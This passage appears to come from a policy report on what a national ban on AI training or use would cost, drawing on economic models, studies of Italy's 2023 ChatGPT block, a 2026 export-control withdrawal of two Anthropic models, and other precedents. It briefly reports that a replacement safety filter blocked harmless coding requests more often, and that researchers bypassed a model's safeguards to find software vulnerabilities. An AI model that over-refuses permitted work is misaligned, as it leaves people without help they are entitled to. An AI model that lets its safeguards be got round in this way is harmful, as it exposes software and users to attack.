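A sudden and complete stop to AI investment could do more damage. If half of that investment is spent on imports, stopping it would directly reduce US output by 1.8%. Households would also cut back as their shares lost value. A common rule of thumb is that they spend about 3 cents less a year for every dollar they lose. Applied to the $12.7 trillion loss remaining after a year in McCluskey's model, this comes to about $380 billion, or roughly 1% of US output, and somewhat less because foreigners own some of the shares. Together, the two effects would reduce output by nearly 3%, compared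 with a fall of about 4% from peak to trough in the recession of 2007 to 2009. So the United States could face a serious recession, though most of its economy would carry on.

The dot-com crash suggests that the US economy might suffer less than this. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between 2000 and 2002, yet the recession of 2001 was one of the mildest on record. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. It may not be able to cut rates that sharply again. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF doesn't expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028. Vamvakidis and Wu add that high government debt leaves much less room for a rescue than in the past.

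A ban would also come at a bad time. AI investment is offsetting much of the harm from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026).

A ban would free up some of the resources that AI now uses. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If that demand fell, borrowing could become cheaper for home buyers and other businesses, and power companies would have more electricity to sell them. But builders and lenders need time to shift to other projects, so the losses would come before most of these gains. None of these estimates includes the growth that better AI might have produced over the following decades, and losing that growth could matter far more than a recession.

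### How the law's design changes the bill

Letting people keep running existing models would reduce the cost of a ban the most. In McCluskey's model, a pause on training leaves AI revenue in 2028 almost the same as in 2027. A ban on use would eliminate that revenue, force every firm that relied on a model to replace it at once, and leave lenders with data centres that had no paying tenants. The saving is available only if the existing models are safe enough to run.

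Data centres intended for training could instead serve chatbot users or run weather forecasts and drug simulations. These other markets probably wouldn't fill all the planned buildings, but a half-finished site with a grid connection would still be valuable, since power is scarce. Chips are a more urgent problem because they go out of date. A company that writes off its chips over five years loses a fifth of their cost for every year they stand idle.

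Advance notice of a ban would help builders redirect projects and give workers time to find other jobs. It would do little for shareholders, because share prices fall when investors hear the news. It would also encourage each laboratory to start one last, very large training run before the deadline, the kind of run a ban is supposed to prevent. A government could stop the largest runs immediately and give companies longer to wind down construction and chip orders.

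Compensating investors would not make a ban cheaper for the country as a whole, since taxpayers would bear the losses instead, but it could prevent a chain of defaults. Repaying the $650 billion of debt in the circular deals that the IMF reviewed would cost about 2% of a year's US output. Paying lenders but not shareholders would protect the financial system for less than compensating everyone. If the government promised the money too early, however, companies would be tempted to borrow more and build faster, knowing that it would cover the losses.

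A credible rule for ending a pause might be worth more to investors than keeping the pause short, because share prices in McCluskey's model depend more on how fast AI develops afterward than on how long the pause lasts. His model doesn't cover a permanent ban, which would also take away the growth he expects after 2030 and would presumably cost shareholders much more.

The Sanders-Casar bill looks expensive by these standards because it gives no notice, sets no date for resuming, and might remove models already on sale from the market.

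### Hosts, suppliers and customers

The United States would lose the most from its own ban, because it hosts the leading laboratories and the companies that build for them. The countries that make the hardware would also suffer. 凤凰网 reports that South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier and Japan's were up by a fifth, in a boom that has hidden weak spending at home. The IMF has also raised its growth forecasts for Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI equipment. An American ban would take away many of these countries' orders, and they would have no say in it.

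A country that only buys AI services could ban large training runs at almost no immediate cost, since nobody there is doing any. If it banned the use of those services, its firms would stop paying subscriptions to American companies but would lose tools they presumably considered worth more than the price.

Such a country would probably lose more from an American ban than from its own. Its pension funds own American shares, and the IMF has warned that a sharp fall in AI investment would reduce demand and raise borrowing costs even in economies with little technology of their own. Britain, which hosts Google DeepMind and some large data centres, is somewhere in between, but a British ban would only slightly affect the American share prices that matter to British savers.

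The countries that could ban training cheaply are therefore mostly those whose bans would delay dangerous AI the least. The Netherlands is an exception because it produces chipmaking machines, but banning their export would be expensive, since their manufacturer, ASML, is the country's most valuable company.

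## What have earlier national bans cost?

Estimates of the losses from a future AI pause rely on modelling, because no country has given up AI development. However, Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 each cut people off from AI systems they were already using, and other governments have given up nuclear power, nuclear weapons and public funding for a field of research. Economists have measured several of the resulting losses. Neither AI case required anyone to stop training models, so both are a better guide to a ban on using chatbots than to a ban on building new models.

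### Italy's block on ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI found a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority decided that the company was breaking privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked access from internet addresses in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data in training.

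The block came without warning and applied to only one country, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people in countries that still had ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. On an average day, about 2.4% of these users released a new version of some software. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the figure fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half, in the first two working days of the block. The gap between them and users in Austria and France then disappeared.

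There was no clear change in broader measures of activity or among Italians who listed no organisation. Italians' use of Tor and searches for virtual private networks rose sharply. Both tools hide a user's location. The economists thought programmers had probably lost time getting round the block.

The revised version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), no longer has the 50% fall as its headline result. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They also replaced releases with a wider measure of output, which did not change significantly overall, although Italians closed roughly a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced programmers became more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing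 anything on a given day rose by about 8%, and project owners accepted more of their work. The economists suggest that wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, but they can't rule out that ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months that included the whole block. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, by 6.4%, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT, whereas the Monash study found that they did better without it.

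The results may differ partly because four days is a short time in a software project. A real ban would last much longer, so the four-month study is the more useful guide. It probably still understates the effect of a complete ban on AI tools, because Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Both studies also count public activity on one website, which is a rough measure of what programmers produce for their employers.

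The share price results were much more alarming. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the block, shares in the more exposed Italian companies underperformed those in the less exposed ones by about 9%. Smaller and newer companies suffered most.

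The 9% figure is a gap between two groups of companies, not a national loss, and the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Large, established companies may have gained a little if the block held back smaller competitors, as the researchers suggest.

The 9% is also too large to reflect only four weeks without a chatbot. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Either investors expected Italy to restrict AI for much longer, or the estimate includes the effect of something else that hurt those industries in April 2023. The first explanation is plausible, because the exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

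*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same researchers, found a smaller but more direct effect. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Forecasts from the analysts in Italy also became less accurate.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

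On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

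The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular thing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that the order covered any export, re-export or transfer within a country to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for all its customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

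The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The essay casts doubt on whether answering a question over the internet counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, so a government that wanted to stop Anthropic from training a successor would need a different law.

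The withdrawal ended through negotiation. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so users were still somewhat worse off after the ban ended. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about new weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

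The best evidence on the cost comes from a study of programmers. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 people who used Fable in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable. It measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. Having Fable raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so there may have been no effect. The Fable users each proposed about 4.8 changes a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

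They had an easy substitute in Opus 4.8, which was named in three-quarters of their labelled changes during the suspension, though it scored about 11 points lower than Fable on a standard coding test. In the two weeks after Fable came back, only 27% of the group's labelled changes named it, down from 82% before the order, even though Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described developers as eagerly awaiting its return. Price may be one reason for the drop, since Anthropic began charging extra for Fable after the first week.

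The study could easily have missed real losses. About 93% of the group's changes were already succeeding before Fable came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, programmers had approved 95% of the successful ones themselves, so success shows that the programmers were satisfied but not that the code was good. And nobody had come to depend on Fable after three days. Some businesses also faced extra work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised the law firm's clients to find every internal tool that called either model and disable or reroute it.

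The order may also have weakened security. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese company filled the gap. Nobody seems to have measured whether defenders missed any attacks as a result.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, argue that the episode did larger and more lasting harm because foreign customers learned not to depend on American AI. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that no border could cut off. A Japanese laboratory advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

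These companies clearly saw a marketing opportunity, but Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight. Chinese models were also already popular. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that they had held the top four places the previous week on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models. Some customers may well have lost trust in American suppliers, but these facts don't show how many.

The withdrawal resembles the start of a training ban in one respect, because Fable's users went back to the previous model, much as everyone would if companies could no longer build new ones. Hua also studied 1,208 programmers who switched to a new model at one of five ordinary upgrades in 2026, and found no significant rise in the share of changes that succeeded. Missing one upgrade therefore seems to do programmers little harm in the short run. Missing ten could do more harm, because people give better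 models different work once they have learned what the models can do.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's phase-out of nuclear power is a well-measured example of a rich country giving up a technology that worked. The government decided on it after the accident at the Fukushima power station in Japan in March 2011. Ten of the country's 17 reactors had closed by the end of 2017, and the last three closed in April 2023.

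The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's reactor closures up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a statistical model on hourly records from power stations to predict how the other plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

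A 2019 working paper put the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about 12 billion dollars a year, more than 70% of it from an estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year caused by air pollution. The final version lowered the total to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of the German economy, and still attributed most of it to deaths. It concluded that someone would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worth the price.

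Most of the harm came from the coal that replaced nuclear power. Coal smoke kills people, but if a country banned large training runs, the main substitutes would be older models and human workers, which do not cause that kind of damage. The financial comparison is less reassuring. German industry could carry on much as before because coal power runs a factory as well as nuclear power does. Nuclear power was also a mature technology. The study measures the cost of producing the same electricity another way, but a ban on AI development would give up abilities nobody has yet had.

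The phase-out also shows that a harmful ban can survive because the people it harms may be hard to identify. People saw the explosions at Fukushima on television, but no family in Germany could know that a relative had died because a reactor had closed. The companies that lost money were easier to identify, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about 2.4 billion euros in compensation.

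### The limits on stem-cell funding

The closest measured case to a restriction on research is the limit President George W. Bush imposed in August 2001 on US federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed, because making new ones destroyed embryos. Private and state funding stayed legal. President Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009.

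Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted the papers that built on the field's founding discoveries, and compared the American share with that in RNA interference, another young field of biology that the policy did not affect. American output after 2001 was 35% to 40% lower than they would have expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years or so, and then American scientists began to catch up.

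The recovery was uneven. Researchers at elite universities and those with partners abroad led it, because wealthy employers and foreign colleagues gave them more ways around the limit. The 3 billion dollars that California's voters approved for stem-cell research in 2004 also helped.

A ban on AI training would be much stricter because it would also forbid private spending, which funds nearly all frontier AI. Output inside the United States would probably fall further and recover less. But the stem-cell case suggests that the best-connected researchers would be the first to continue through partners abroad, and that restricting research at home can change who does the work and where without stopping it. The study measured papers, so it does not show whether any patient waited longer for a treatment.

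### South Africa's bombs and Japan's guns

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ended the programme, technicians took the bombs apart, and in 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until 1993. International inspectors then used the programme's records to check that the country had declared all its weapons material.

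South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs without any rival giving up anything in return, but it lost very little by doing so. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with the rest of the world. Some historians add that white leaders did not want to leave the bombs to a black majority government. Nobody earned a living by selling the weapons, and no hospital or business used them. The country also kept the enriched uranium, so it still had some of what it would need to start again.

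Tokugawa Japan is the most famous example of a country that gave up a useful technology, but also the least reliable one. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543 and the Japanese soon made them in huge numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country in the early 1600s, they restricted gunmaking, and warriors went back to the sword. According to Perrin, guns played almost no part in Japanese life until American warships arrived in 1853.

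Perrin was a professor of English, and specialists in Japanese history have disputed much of this. The shoguns licensed and controlled guns but never banned them outright. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that farmers owned many guns, mainly to protect their crops from wild animals. Soldiers used guns less because the country was at peace for more than two centuries, with no powerful neighbour trying to invade.

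Japan's story therefore doesn't show that a society can choose to abandon a decisive weapon while its rivals keep it, nor does it clearly show what a society loses by doing so. Japan was weak in 1853 because it lacked steamships and modern industry as well as modern guns, and historians can't separate the effect of gun control from the effect of its long isolation.

### What made restraint last or fail

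Historical reviews suggest that restraint is more common than these few cases imply. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common it is because they notice the technologies that were built and rarely hear of those that were abandoned. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, worked towards nuclear weapons and then stopped.

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists many other examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), including human cloning and geoengineering. She also mentions that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Societies can evidently forgo valuable technologies for decades, even when doing so is unwise.

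But many technologies on such lists were expected to bring little profit or military power, which made them easier to give up. The table compares the cases above with an American ban on large AI training runs.

| Case | Substitutes | Visible harm | Who produced it | Foreign rivals | Ease of concealment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Other AI tools | A leak of personal data | One company | Not a major concern | Easy for users | Lifted after four weeks |
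| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older models | None | One company | Chinese AI companies | Hard for the company | Lifted after 19 days |
| German nuclear power | Coal, imports and later renewables | The accident at Fukushima | Four utilities | None that mattered | Impossible | Permanent so far |
| US stem-cell funding | Private and state money, partners abroad | None; the objection was moral | Many laboratories | Scientists in other countries | Little need, since the work was legal | Lifted after eight years |
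| South African bombs | None needed as threats receded | None in South Africa | The state | Fading | Possible for years | Permanent so far |
| Tokugawa guns | Swords and bows in peacetime | Past civil wars | Licensed gunsmiths | None nearby until the 1850s | Easy in villages | Never a full ban |
| US ban on large training runs | Existing and foreign models | The Hugging Face break-in, with no known deaths | A few companies | Chinese companies | Hard for large runs, easier for small ones | Not tried |

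Seven cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially as people remember them partly because they are unusual. Still, foreign rivalry stands out, because none of the countries that kept up their restraint believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from that restraint. Germany's neighbours kept their reactors, but this didn't threaten Germany, which could buy their electricity. A government would be in a very different position if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world.

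Good substitutes make a ban easier to live with, but they can also defeat its purpose. Programmers who lost Fable barely slowed down. But if people respond to a ban on American training by switching to equally dangerous foreign models, the lack of disruption is a sign that the ban isn't working.

Visible harm helps a government start a ban, even when the harm happens in another country, as with Fukushima. AI has had no comparable disaster. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed specialists, but most people could not see any damage. Moral objections can also be enough to start a ban, as they were for stem cells, though a new president could reverse that policy on his own.

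Concealment is less of a problem for a ban when the banned activity is large. Nobody could run a secret reactor in Germany, and a frontier training run would be almost as hard to hide from the American government. But South Africa concealed its bombs for about a decade. Small AI projects would be hard to eliminate, much like the guns in Tokugawa villages, which officials could count and license but never remove.

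A ban is easy to impose when there are few producers. It took only one letter to withdraw Fable from every customer, whereas stem-cell research was spread over many laboratories. But a single company can also bargain with officials. OpenAI and Anthropic each got their products back within weeks because officials wanted specific things the companies could supply, such as age checks or a better filter. Developers would not be able to end a ban that quickly if they first had to prove they could control a superintelligence.

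## What would a ban cost people apart from income?

Most of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out came from early deaths, which national output figures do not include. An AI ban might also lead to deaths by delaying medical advances, and it would affect who gets hired and what researchers may do or publish. The size of these effects depends on whether the law forbids developing new models, using existing ones or doing research.

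### Medicines that arrive late

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so going without one means deaths that it could have prevented. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient at once but offers the only chance of a long life.

His simplest calculation compares building a superintelligence now with never building one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If treatments kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Where *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everybody immediately, building it raises life expectancy if

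(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

That doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation ignores future generations and any progress that ordinary medicine would make. It also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%. Suppose the risk is 75%, as the AI Futures Project judges. People would have an average of 40 years left if nobody built the system. Building it would raise that average to 350 if it could defeat ageing, but lower it to 15 if it could add only 20 years to their lives.

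Most supporters of a ban want to delay superintelligence, at least at first. If a superintelligence would have prevented every death, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths, at 170,000 a day. That is about 0.75% of the world's population, so the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. McAleese's guess of a one-point cut per year of safety research is just above this threshold, and the 35-point cut in Gan's scenario is far above it. In Bostrom's fuller model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, but it is longer if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow.

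But a superintelligence would not prevent every death from its first day, because somebody would have to test each new treatment. According to ProMarket, bringing a drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, mostly because of clinical trials and the drugs that fail in them. It cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules that AI had helped discover. In Phase 1 trials, which check safety in a small group of people, 80% to 90% succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in the past. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients, about 40% succeeded, as in the past. Together these rates imply that about 34% of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, compared with 20% of other drugs, though the sample is small.

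One such drug, rentosertib, treats a lung disease that typically kills people within two to four years of diagnosis. It improved lung function in a small Phase 2 study, and PharmaVoice reports that it is now entering a 52-week Phase 3 trial in China. A ban on new models would not stop that trial, and a smarter model could not shorten it. But a smarter model might pick better drugs to test, and even a year's delay matters to patients with so little time left.

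Existing models could still do a great deal. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if AI never improved, it would change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Researchers could also train specialised models within the law's limit. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ceiling in MIRI's draft would prohibit training it again without an exception. The Sanders-Casar cutoff is ten times higher and would allow it. A ban on use would do far more immediate harm, because doctors and drug researchers would lose tools they already have.

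If only one country stopped, its patients could eventually take medicines that foreign AI had helped to develop. Fewer people would then die because of the ban than in these estimates, but the ban would also improve safety less.

### Jobs lost and jobs protected

An American training ban would quickly eliminate jobs in data-centre construction and at AI companies. It would also protect jobs that better models would have taken over, though nobody can say how many. In Plan A, where development continues, a dividend replaces most Americans' wages but cannot replace the experience and sense of purpose people get from work.

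The best evidence on AI's effect on jobs so far concerns young people, and it is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed American payroll records and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. That left young people's employment in the most exposed occupations 19% behind the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier.

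Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing more staff. These declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Young people did worse in work that relies on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on skills learned through practice.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January, when the gap was 16%, that AI had not caused it. The gap has since widened, and the Stanford economists still find it when they exclude technology firms and allow for the rise in interest rates, but they don't claim to have proved that AI is responsible. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people widely used generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference.

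In France too, *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are also ending, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other firms.

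Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs AI could most easily take over. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. Bank of Canada researchers did find a growing gap between the rates at which workers in the most and least exposed occupations find jobs. The Logic reports that it widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 in 2025. The researchers call this an early signal and do not attribute it to AI alone.

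A ban on further development would leave in use the models behind any effect AI has had on these workers so far, and employers are still working out how to use them. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. A ban on new models would therefore do little for a graduate who can't find a first office job, and the gap could keep widening. It would do more for experienced staff whose work today's models can't do. A ban on use might bring back some jobs for beginners, but it would deprive everyone else of a useful tool.

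A development ban would give workers and schools more time to adapt. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the economist Anton Korinek says that societies had decades to adjust to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adjust to AI. He and more than 200 other economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement asking governments to prepare for this change, though they did not ask for a ban.

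### Monitoring, secrecy and prison

Few people would notice a limit on large training runs at first. MIRI's draft would leave up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and hardly any household or small business could afford that many. Cloud companies and their customers would be more affected, because inspectors might see what they were running.

Monitoring would spread further if developers learned to split a training run among many small sites. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or intelligence agencies could search for such projects. Either method would mean watching many people who had done nothing wrong.

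Limits on research threaten liberty more than limits on machines alone, because they also restrict ideas. A mathematician who found a more efficient way to train models might have to keep it secret. One proposal would go further and restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearance. That would slow progress, but also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is and whether the ban is still necessary. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods.

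The Sanders-Casar bill's prison terms, which also cover recklessness, could discourage legal research. A university's lawyers might tell a laboratory to stop studying how models hack or how they improve themselves, even if the aim was to make models safer. A company could hire specialists to explain the limits, but a student would probably choose another subject.

American courts would probably accept a limit on training more readily than a limit on publication, because publishing a method is speech, while training a model means running machines. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in an encryption case that source code can be protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could hear the case.

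Supporters of a ban can reply that democracies already restrict dangerous research and remain free. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out, and passing it on to harm the country can lead to life in prison. American laboratories that hold anthrax or Ebola must register with the government and accept inspections, and the FBI vets their staff. Most physicists and biologists never come across these rules.

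M. Beatriz Dias and colleagues estimated in 2010 that research on anthrax and Ebola cost two to five times as much per published paper after the United States tightened its rules on dangerous germs. Attempts to keep information secret can fail. In 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

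Nuclear secrecy also covers a narrow subject with few civilian uses, whereas a better way to train AI could help a hospital or a translation service as well as someone building a superintelligence. A law restricting only methods for training the largest general-purpose models would fit the nuclear precedent fairly well, but one covering machine learning in general would affect far more people, most of them doing harmless work.

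### Does reliance make a ban harder?

More than a billion people use AI, and Barnett argues that as they come to depend on it, they would lose more from a ban and be less likely to support one. The losses from stopping become more obvious as businesses, armies and households build AI into what they do, even if he is right that the danger of continuing is greater. Voters may support further development because AI does dangerous jobs or helps find medicines, or just because companies promise that it will.

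Some people also grow attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Barnett adds that AI companies will become richer and more influential, and could use their models to persuade the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics.

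Barnett acknowledges that lost jobs and criminal misuse could push opinion the other way, as happens in McCluskey's scenario. Polls so far show no sign that wider use of AI has made Americans more supportive of faster development. Many evidently use AI but still want it to develop more slowly.

People's reliance on today's chatbots is mainly an obstacle to a ban on using them. Someone who depends on a chatbot could support a ban on training its successor and lose nothing immediately, which is one reason Barnett wants to let existing models keep running. Reliance would also be an obstacle to a development ban if people had planned around better models, as investors already have.

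An accident might quickly make a ban popular, but people would have to be able to recover from the accident. A government that waits for public alarm before passing a ban may find that its hospitals and armed forces can no longer manage without the kind of system that caused the accident.

### Who would pay and who would gain

If a ban reduces the danger of losing control of AI, everyone in the world benefits. But people in the country that adopts it would bear most of the losses, and some of them would lose much more than others.

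| Group | If the law stops new training | If it also stops use |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill people | Later treatments, if better AI would have found them sooner | Their doctors also lose current tools |
| Young office workers | Little change, since employers keep today's models | More jobs for beginners |
| Experienced professionals | Protection from models that could do their work | The same, but without AI to help them |
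| AI researchers | Fewer jobs, and perhaps limits on publishing | Almost no commercial work |
| Companies with strong models | Fewer new rivals, but no better models to sell | Loss of nearly all AI revenue |
| People who talk to chatbots for company | Little change | Loss of the companion |

Old and young people would have different interests even if they agreed about the risks. Suppose that a superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's method, someone with 10 years left would live longer on average if it were built, as long as the risk of catastrophe was below 67%. For someone with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25%. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to people who are worse off shortens the best delay.

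Women might gain more than men from protection against AI at work. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* that women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to generative AI, but only 49.5% of all jobs. Bookkeepers, administrators and secretaries are the most exposed. Because today's models can already do some of this work, a ban on use would protect these women more than a ban on development.

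Poorer countries could keep using existing models, including open-weight ones they can run themselves. But they might lose more than rich countries by going without better models, because cheap medical advice is most valuable where there are few doctors. Existing models also tend to be weaker in languages with little written material, and developers could improve them only within the law's limits on retraining.

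Barnett's plan would also make it harder for these countries to own AI chips or make their own. Small buyers would rent chips, and governments would sell chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections. Renting would still give many people access, but a hospital in Kenya that rented American chips could lose them if the US government changed its rules, much as foreign customers lost Fable in June. On the other hand, Kenyans would suffer as much as anyone if humans lost control of AI, and without a ban they have no say in how much risk American and Chinese companies take.

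A ban on training would give more power to the state and to companies that already have strong models. Officials would know where the large computers were and decide who could train on them, and the companies would face fewer new competitors. A ban on use would remove most of the companies' advantage but give officials even more control over ordinary people.

Power could also become very concentrated without a ban. Ajay Agrawal, another economist quoted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, says AI could either raise living standards broadly or "severely" concentrate wealth, depending on how societies prepare. A ban might prevent a few companies from becoming far richer and more powerful, even if it protected their current position.

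Legislators could limit the state's new powers by requiring court approval for inspections and making inspectors publish what they find. These limits would be harder to apply to the armed forces because, as Barnett warns, states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

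## What growth would be lost, and when would the price be worth paying?

The largest economic cost of a ban may be the growth it prevents. Unlike a recession, this loss would not appear in the statistics, because nobody can observe the income that better AI would have produced over the following decades. Forecasts of that income differ enormously.

### Why forecasts run from 0.1% to 30%

In the three years after ChatGPT appeared, economists and AI researchers published forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the gap to three disputes.

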